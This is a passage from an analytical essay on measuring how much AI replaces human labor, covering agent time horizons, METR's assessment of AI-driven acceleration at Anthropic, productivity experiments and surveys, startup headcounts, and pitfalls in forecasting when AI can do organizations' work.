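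Even so, selection and exact specifications don't fully explain the results. In 2025, the same companies had the same reasons to publish and could have chosen equally well-specified projects, but they had nothing comparable to show. Experts were also surprised. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) recalls predicting that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor announced a rough one days later.

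The projects also went well beyond what measured time horizons suggested. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, while six months of an engineer's work is about 1,000 hours. Cotra concludes that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software in March.

The way Carlini's agents worked suggests how this was possible. They wrote the compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with no memory of the others. If the whole job was worth 1,000 hours of human work, the average session did about half an hour of it, far less than the model's horizon. The agents used files, notes and above all tests to continue the project from one session to the next, much as Cotra's argument about dividing long jobs would predict. They got stuck where that division failed, first on the Linux bug that all sixteen tried to fix and later on features that kept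 breaking one another.

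## Evidence from inside real companies

The agents' large projects were jobs that somebody had picked for them, whereas a company's own records also cover ordinary work. A company that adopts AI may find three different changes in those records. It may deliver the same output with fewer people, which is the only one of the three that counts as replacement. It may keep its people and deliver more. Or its people may do extra work that nobody would have paid them to do before, because it now costs almost nothing.

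If AI makes each of a firm's 100 employees 25% more productive, 80 of them can do the work of 100. If customers want no more than before, the firm needs only those 80, and AI has replaced the other 20. If customers will buy everything the firm can make, it keeps all 100 and produces what used to take 125 people. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so whether anyone loses a job depends on demand.

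Tom Cunningham of METR calls the extra work "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's own office, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Suppose a job like that would take 20 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, but the result is worth only two hours of the person's time. Nobody would have done it by hand, so the real gain is one hour, not 19. A headcount equivalent based on everything a firm produces would count all 20 hours. It should count only output that would have been worth producing without AI.

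### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI developers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, so large effects should appear there first. The most detailed outside look at one of them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists the internal data they saw, including training metrics, the computing used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up.

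METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the case depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

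The estimate varies considerably with the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI contributes 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.18 times its old rate. AI would then be multiplying the company's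 pace by about 1.6, a little less than the overall increase of 1.9 times.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had happened and to state its main conclusions. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public is left with one benchmark index and the judgment of a few well-placed people, who did not entirely agree.

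The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account understated how much AI had sped up its work. The risk report it published in August acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two, with an overall speed-up above two considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

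*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running comment thread by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar factor, but only from late 2025. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

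This seems to me the most serious objection to METR's reading, and METR partly accepts it, because it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The remaining disagreement is over what has kept the pace up since then, and the evidence that could settle it is redacted.

Even on METR's reading, Anthropic's records show that AI multiplied people's output but did not replace people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model.

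### How AI can write most of the code while progress rises much less

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa tries to estimate the true gain in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with.

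The first step is to allow for the rest of a researcher's job. If researchers spent a fraction β of their time on code before AI, and their output of code has risen by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives

U = M^β,

where *U* is the increase in a researcher's total output. With half the time spent on code, eight times the code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

Research also requires computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply it. Kwa uses a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the speed of research and development grows as labor to the power 0.55 when computing power stays the same. On that assumption, multiplying labor by 2.8 multiplies the speed of research by about 1.8.

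AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an early METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by that factor turns the eightfold increase into one of 4.4, and the rest of the chain shrinks with it:

| Increase in | Taking the eightfold figure as it stands | If AI code is 1.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 4.4 times |
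| A researcher's total output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed of research and development | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person reached 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't write noticeably wordier code, so most of the later rise must have another cause. After allowing for AI helping less with important code than with trivial code, Kwa estimates a researcher's total output at about 2.5 times the old level.

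The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for other kinds of work. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even free and instantaneous code would at most double their output of both, by the same logic as the fivefold ceiling on delegation. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the extra code is replacing other work, such as careful thought about which experiment to run, or that much of it has little value, and line counts can't show which.

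*My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of personal best guesses from early April, gave lower estimates. It put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6x and the resulting speed-up in AI progress at 1.15x to 1.2x. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Larger training runs and more data contribute the rest.

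#### From doubled progress back to people

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the same chain in reverse, starting from METR's doubling and asking how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment. If training compute is growing at the same rate as before, all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms, which must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the labor figure may now need to be about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

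The result depends heavily on whether Anthropic's progress has really doubled in speed. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress. METR obtained an acceleration of 1.4 when it included all developers' models. If that is Anthropic's true figure, the same shares imply that algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. Squaring this gives a 2.6- to 3.2-fold increase in researcher productivity, before any correction for the easy ideas running out, which is close to what Kwa calculated from lines of code in July. The public evidence is therefore compatible with researchers being three times or ten times as productive.

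Converting either number into a headcount also requires knowing how a team's output grows with its size. Cotra suggests picturing a researcher who lives through ten days for every day outside, rather than a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one. If output grows with team size to the power 0.75, the value that Imas and colleagues chose for illustration, matching that researcher would take 10^(1/0.75), or about 22, people. With the exponent of 0.55 from Ringelmann's rope-pulling groups, it would take about 66.

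Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this acceleration by hiring any number of people. If so, its AI has no headcount equivalent at this deadline, for the same reason that no number of programmers can do the twenty-hour repair in five hours. The measure would then be unable to quantify AI's contribution at the organization where that contribution may be largest.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

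In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about AI's part in its own development, reports that by September AI was making 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind, and between 80% and 90% at OpenAI and Anthropic. But only 11.9% of the changes that DeepMind's staff submitted for merging were fully autonomous. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the agent repeatedly or rewrite core parts by hand.

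Neither percentage measures labor. DeepMind counts a change as fully autonomous if a person gave instructions fewer than three times. Suppose an engineer spends twenty minutes giving an agent four instructions for a change that would once have taken the engineer eight hours. The change falls in the 88% that are not fully autonomous, even though the engineer's time has fallen by 96%. A change that needed one instruction and then three hours of reading would count among the 12% that are. Readers could estimate how many engineers the agents replace only if DeepMind published the hours people spend on each change.

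Then, at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a significant factor in the lab's recent gains and quicker releases (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The two statements could both be true. AI could have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred, keeping the trend straight, or its effect could have grown after the October data ended. Still, an index measured over time deserves more weight than an executive's explanation of a success.

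OpenAI's published figures are hard to convert into an estimate of speed-up. The 80–90% share of code written by agents is consistent with the 16-minute internal time horizon mentioned earlier. Agents there seem to write most of the code in pieces that people still have to choose and check.

The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind may be real. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed in April that Anthropic was getting the largest engineering speed-up of the three companies and DeepMind by far the smallest, because DeepMind had weaker coding models and less practice using them. But the difference may also come from how it was measured, since the two companies measured themselves on different indexes and Anthropic allowed outsiders in.

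### Experiments on people at work

An experiment can avoid most of these difficulties by randomly assigning who gets the AI. METR's first such experiment was small and is now dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on mature software projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. Developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

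METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the people who gained most from it, so their absence lowered the estimated speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure time accurately when developers ran several agents at once. The raw results showed some speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable. It thinks developers are probably faster with AI now than in early 2025.

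METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests a way around the refusals, which is to give everyone AI and vary only how good it is. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

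Everyone in the pilot had the same job, so Cadillac tasks can't inflate the result. A firm with an endless supply of independent jobs like this one could replace 100 people using Opus 4.6 with about 55 people using Fable 5. This result comes closer to measuring replacement than anything in the Anthropic assessment.

However, the pilot covers only one task, which suits AI unusually well because anyone can check at once whether the script has become faster. Participants also didn't have to decide whether speeding up the script was worth a day's work. The 1.8 compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the total effect of using AI compared with using none. Multiplying it by an estimate for Opus 4.6 from some other kind of work wouldn't give that total either.

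#### Asking people how much AI helps them

Most companies rely on surveys, which are cheaper. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI tools had multiplied the speed of their work by a median of 3 but its value by only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected this gap because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. The same respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first experiment, which covered that month, found a slowdown, so it may be sensible to discount the other survey answers too, though the experiment studied a different group of people.

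Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers can vary severalfold with the wording of the question. *My picture of the present in AI* contrasts two versions. Engineers asked how long their current work would take without AI might say 3 to 20 times as long. But they have already shifted towards work that AI makes easy and jobs they previously lacked the skills to do. The better question is how much faster they would have to work without AI to be as well off as they are with it. The essay's answer in April was 1.6 times.

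In March, Anthropic's staff reported being a median of four times as productive with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on the stricter reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

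### Ordinary firms

Outside the AI industry, the effects are smaller and the data are coarser. According to Imas and colleagues' summary of the labor market, employment has not changed much, but startups are leaner, hierarchies are flatter, and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising.

Data on startups come closest to a headcount comparison. Kim and Koning found that AI-native startups, which build their business around AI from the beginning, employ about 25% fewer people than other startups. If both kinds of firm produced the same amount, 75 people with AI would match the output of 100 without it, an uplift of 1.33.

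An AI-native startup may have few employees for reasons other than AI replacing workers. It may be young, poorly funded or in an industry that needs few people, and AI-native firms are likely to be concentrated in software. Founders who believe in AI may also choose to stay small, whether or not AI can do the missing work. Some firms pay contractors or other companies for work that a rival does with its own staff. Comparing startups of the same age, industry and funding removes some of these problems, but an AI-native firm that is 25% smaller and sells 25% less has replaced nobody, so the comparison also has to match firms by what they deliver. Even then, the "replaced" workers are people the firm never hired, so they won't appear in layoff records.

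Profit is a worse guide. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. A firm that replaces a tenth of its staff with AI may show no extra profit if its competitors do the same and they all cut prices, or if the savings go to its AI suppliers. Another may earn more because AI improves its advertising, without replacing any employees. The survey question is also crude, because the share answering "yes" can stay at 37% while the effect inside those companies doubles.

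The shortfall in white-collar jobs is large enough to suggest that AI is replacing workers, but it can't establish that. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people firms never hired, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause.

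The timing is a problem for that explanation. The fall began in the spring of 2023, about two years before the best model could complete even a one-hour software task half the time, so AI can hardly have been doing the work of hundreds of thousands of office staff then. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom are obvious alternative explanations for the early part of the fall. AI may well explain more of the later part, but a single national total isn't enough to separate the causes.

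AI can also reduce hiring without doing anyone's job. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that firms have cut back on hiring junior software engineers mostly because they are uncertain about what AI will do. Employees are hard to let go once hired, so it is safer to wait. An unfilled job then reflects what managers expect of AI, and if they are wrong, the work goes undone.

A firm could identify replacement from ordinary records of a particular function, such as invoicing, if those records began before it used AI. Suppose three of the ten people in the invoicing department leave and nobody takes their place. AI has replaced three people if the department still sends the same number of correct invoices on time, the remaining seven are not working longer hours, and the errors have not moved to another department.

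### Slow adoption or missing ability

One explanation for the muted effects is that AI can already do far more than firms use it for. Companies take years to change their procedures, give software access to their data and rewrite contracts. The opposing explanation is that AI lacks the ability. Imas and colleagues argue that high benchmark scores haven't led to economic transformation because coordination is weak.

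AI developers provide a useful test because slow adoption is a weak explanation for limited gains there. Their staff know the models well, get them before anyone else, and have strong reasons to use them. If adoption were the only obstacle, these companies should already look transformed. Anthropic may have doubled its pace, which is a large gain, but DeepMind found no significant acceleration even with AI making nine in ten of its code changes. In April, in a passage Kwa quotes, Anthropic described its gains as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Coordination is therefore probably not the only ability that is lacking.

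The test isn't entirely fair to AI, because research at these companies has to wait for experiments to run on expensive hardware. An accounting firm doesn't have this constraint, so it might gain more output from the same help. But AI is best at programming, so the accountants would probably get less help from it.

The AI-native startups are informative for the same reason as the AI developers. They had no old procedures to replace and no staff to retrain, yet they apparently still need about three-quarters as many people. If that figure is roughly right, slow adoption can't be the main reason that firms still need most of their employees, though it may explain much of the difference between those startups and a large insurance company. The figure will also lag behind the technology, since a firm's staff partly reflects the models available when it hired them. Following the same startups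 as models improve would help separate the effect of slow adoption from that of the limits of current AI. Their adoption is already nearly complete, so any further fall in the number of people they need for the same output would have to come from better AI.

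## How these measures can mislead forecasters

Forecasters already use these measures to predict when AI will do the work of whole organizations. They can reach very different dates from the same data, depending on how they extrapolate from one agent's results to an organization's.

A job that takes ten people a month is about 1,670 person-hours of work, at 167 hours per person, and one that takes a hundred people a year is about 200,000, at 2,000 hours per person. The November figures from Kinniment and colleagues give a starting horizon of 27 hours, which doubles every 3.6 months.

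The simplest method treats person-hours as the length of a task. Getting from 27 hours to 1,670 takes log₂(1,670/27), or about six doublings, which is 21 months. The larger job takes almost thirteen doublings, or 46 months. Another method uses the time the team takes. If neither team could finish sooner by adding people, the horizon has to reach only one month for the smaller job or one year for the larger. If large projects are collections of 80-hour pieces, an 80-hour horizon is enough for either job, and AI reaches it in about six months.

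The table also gives results for a doubling time of seven months, the long-run rate METR (2026) found again in January after revising its tasks.

| What the horizon has to reach | Ten people for a month, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, every 7 months | 100 people for a year, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the person-hours | 21 months | 42 months | 46 months | 90 months |
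| The team time | 9 months | 18 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| One 80-hour piece | 6 months | 11 months | 6 months | 11 months |

On the faster trend, the date when AI could do a year's work by a hundred people depends on what a forecaster assumes about coordination. Treating the total person-hours as the length of one task gives September 2030, which is too late if the work divides well. Treating the work as 80-hour pieces gives May 2027, which is too early if agents can't divide the work, notice which parts have failed and fit the rest together. METR's data can't show which date is right, because they come from single agents working on single jobs.

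Even if projects divide, six months is optimistic, because agents would then succeed at only half of 80-hour tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, agents will reach 80% success on 80-hour tasks after 14 or 15 months.

Errors in the horizon matter less than the choice of doubling time. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, moves the dates on the faster trend by about four months. Switching from that trend to the seven-month doubling time delays the largest job by more than three and a half years if jobs are measured in person-hours.

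Forecasts of AI time horizons depend on whether forecasters extrapolate the long-run trend or the recent one. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for these horizons at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the historical rate predicts about 11 hours by November 2026, and the 2025 rate predicts about 25. METR's figure was 27 hours, so a forecaster who trusted the long-run trend would have predicted that horizon too late. The recent trend was more accurate here, but this is only one case, and that trend was based on only a few models.

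### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up.

METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

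November's figure of 27 hours is very close to the January median. Taken at face value, it also means the March forecast is too early by a factor of nearly four.

METR changed its task suite between February and November. If its estimates of 12 hours in February and 27 hours in November were both accurate, time horizons would have doubled only about every eight months, but METR's November analysis gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Working backwards from 27 hours at that faster rate gives about five hours for February, slightly below the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval. Either the old suite overstated Opus 4.6's horizon, the new tasks are harder for their length, or both.

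Cotra's assumption about growth was fine. Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 at the end of December requires doubling every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate METR later found. The forecast's weak point was its starting estimate of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or fewer might have changed the reading to 8 or 20 hours. Cotra knew this and said not to take the number literally. The March forecast also drew on the compiler and the browser, which had unusually exact specifications and which companies had chosen to publish.

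Lee looked at the same chart in April and was more cautious. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every six or seven months, he expected it to complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. He thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. METR's later figures suggest that it was real, so his dates are probably too late.

### Scales without equal steps

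These forecasts predict a number of hours. Many people also want to say how fast AI itself is improving, but Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure can support such a claim.

He argues that test scores, unlike temperatures, don't have equal units. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. But someone who gets six answers right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four, and the step from four to six may be easier or harder than the step from six to eight. So scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

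Time horizons look more solid because they are measured in real units, but capability isn't proportional to those units. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain from that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is an ordinary step of 1.3 doublings.

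Lewis calculates that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's suite. The same results therefore form a rapidly steepening curve when plotted in hours and a fairly straight line when plotted in percentages. He suggests that the curve may steepen because the time a person needs for a task rises sharply as the task gets harder for them. A child could need years of study to answer a question that takes a mathematics student an hour, but few would say that the student is thousands of times better at maths.

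Any trend can be straight on one scale and curved on another, so a forecaster who extends the trend can overestimate or underestimate future progress.

Headcount escapes the problem only for some purposes. Replacing twenty salaries saves twice as much as replacing ten, so headcount has a true zero and equal steps as a measure of labor costs. It doesn't have them as a measure of ability. Suppose that *n* people can write a report of quality 1 − 1/*n*, where 1 is perfect, and that an AI's quality rises by 0.03 each year:

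| Year | Quality of the AI's report | Headcount equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 100 |

The AI improves at a constant rate, but the number of people it can match quadruples in the final year. A forecaster who had seen only the first three figures would probably have expected forty or fifty people in year 4, and would have predicted too late a date for AI to match a hundred.

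Lewis considers economic measures the least bad because people care about them directly. They are still easy to extrapolate badly. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualized rate of 8,400% for five and a half months. If that continued, the company would earn as much as the world economy in early 2028.

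### A yardstick that moves

Newman's problem of self-pollution can distort forecasts too, because the organizations on the human side of the comparison keep adopting AI. Suppose the output of an AI working alone doubles every year, while people with AI tools become 1.5 times as productive every year:

| Year | People replaced, by the standard of year 0 | People replaced, by the standard of the current year |
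|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 | 80 | 24 |

A forecaster who compared AI with current firms would calculate a doubling time of about 2.4 years instead of one year, and would expect further progress far later than it would come. If people's productivity also doubled every year, the measured headcount would stay at ten.

The 1.5 figure is invented, but the effect could be large. The two models in METR's pilot on a fixed research task both came out in 2026, yet an AI that could replace 100 people working with the older model on such a task could replace only about 55 people working with the newer one. The AI-native startups employ about a quarter fewer people than other startups, which may be an early sign that the number of people needed for a given amount of work is also falling in ordinary business.

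Comparing AI with a firm from before AI works for tracking capability, but it's the wrong comparison for forecasting jobs. Employers today choose between AI alone and people who use AI, and AI could outperform an unassisted team years before it makes sense to replace an assisted one. A forecast based on the pre-AI firm would therefore predict job losses too early.

The measured time horizon also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. Wiblin thinks that someone who knows the software well, unlike METR's testers, might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the 27-hour horizon would be 2.7 hours when measured against experienced staff. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so a forecast that ignored the difference would be a year too early on the faster trend.

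### Thresholds that no benchmark registers

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", but two months later he described an earthquake in his profession. According to Wiblin, the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, when tens of thousands of programmers found they could finally leave an agent to do a substantial project. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, shows progress continuing at the pace it had kept since September 2024.

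Wiblin's explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step fell far enough that delegating a well-specified job became quicker than doing it. A job with 50 steps, all of which have to go right, succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 98% reliable and 61% of the time if each is 99% reliable. If checking the result takes half as long as doing the job by hand, delegation saves time only when the agent succeeds more than half the time. An improvement of one percentage point per step is therefore enough to make delegation worthwhile, but it would barely change the score on a benchmark of single steps.

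Forecasters who judge the future by how useful AI has been so far will tend to predict changes too late. Those who mistake a rush of new users for a jump in ability may expect the next jump too soon, when the next threshold could be far off. Coordination has such a threshold in Imas and colleagues' model, where a small improvement can change which firms survive.

### From verifiable work to judgment

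METR's main horizon figures describe verifiable work. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that benchmarks overestimate AI in general because they are limited to such work. Anyone who can write an automatic test for a problem already knows what a solution looks like, and a developer can train a model against the same criterion. But many important problems are hard because nobody yet knows what would count as solving them.

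The essay also questions whether time is a good unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

Recent evaluations give some support to the concern about judgment. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The two models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index are among the six that Hong found fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where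 success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

A forecast that applies the coding trend to a whole company will probably give too early a date, but perhaps not by much. A commenter on *The "Length" of "Horizons"* points out that the trend was similar on METR's cleaner and messier tasks. If a weaker skill improves at the same rate as coding, it lags by a fixed time. The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months on the faster trend.

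Forecasting is harder when one skill improves more slowly than the others. If time horizons for judgment double every seven months while those for coding double every 3.6 months, the gap keeps growing, and judgment determines when AI can run a firm. The doubling rate for judgment may then matter most to the forecast, but without a measurement, forecasters have to guess it.

### What longer jobs cost

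A time horizon does not measure whether an agent is cheaper than a person. Ord suggests that the cost of agents' work may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he calls his evidence from METR's data weak and the trend noisy.

Suppose a person costs $75 an hour, an agent can do a one-hour task for $3, and its cost triples whenever the task doubles in length:

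| Length of task | Cost of a person | Cost of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $75 | $3 |
| 16 hours | $1,200 | $243 |
| 256 hours | $19,200 | $19,683 |
| 1,024 hours | $76,800 | $177,147 |

The agent starts out 25 times cheaper but ends up more than twice as expensive. A forecaster who looked only at the horizon would predict that firms will hand over 1,000-hour jobs as soon as agents can do them, and that prediction would be too early.

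Agents started with a large cost advantage. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated from METR's data that AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. The lower average suggests that AI's cost advantage was much smaller on some tasks than on others.

People disagree about whether costs will become an obstacle. Wiblin concludes that AI companies have relied less on extra computation per task than many people believed. The price of running a given model can also fall, which would move the crossing point in the table to longer jobs. But Wiblin reports that although the price of computing used to drop by about 30% a year, the cost of renting one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, rose by 50% in the first half of 2026, probably because demand for agents grew faster than the supply of chips.

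### When a measure becomes a target

Companies can improve a score without improving much else. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and most of them involved cybersecurity or machine learning. A developer could buy training data for those skills, and getting one or two more tasks right would noticeably raise its model's time horizon.

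The essay doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. OpenAI has said that it targets these skills in its Codex models, and it has commercial reasons to do so. The effect on the chart is the same whether or not it is deliberate, and forecasts for other kinds of work come out too early. This particular weakness no longer applies to METR's new suite, but developers still have good reason to train on long coding tasks.

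A headcount would be even easier to inflate if companies began to advertise it. Without training a better model, a company could raise its number by choosing a job that splits into thousands of pieces, setting a deadline of an hour, and comparing its AI with a bureaucracy. To prevent this, an outside body would need to choose the job, the deadline and the human organization before anyone ran the AI.

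### Milestones for whole organizations

Some forecasters define a milestone directly for an organization, which avoids converting hours into people. The best-known example is the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast defines its coding milestone as the point when a leading AI company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would then have 3,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 90,000 people if their efforts added up without loss. Ord's range of scaling exponents, which comes from much smaller teams, implies that 3,000 agents would produce only as much as about 47 to 231 agents whose work added up fully. A forecaster who treats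 the milestone as equivalent to a 90,000-person organization could therefore make a forecast that is much too early. The definition also doesn't cover deciding which experiments to run.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long a horizon the milestone required. At 80% reliability, Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

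How much this disagreement matters depends on the shape of the trend. Both gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, *k* doublings take

45 · (1 − 0.9^k)

months, which never exceeds 45, however large *k* is. Starting from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of the best model in March 2025, the results are:

| Growth | Time to reach 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | Time to reach 10 years of work (20,000 hours) |
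|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

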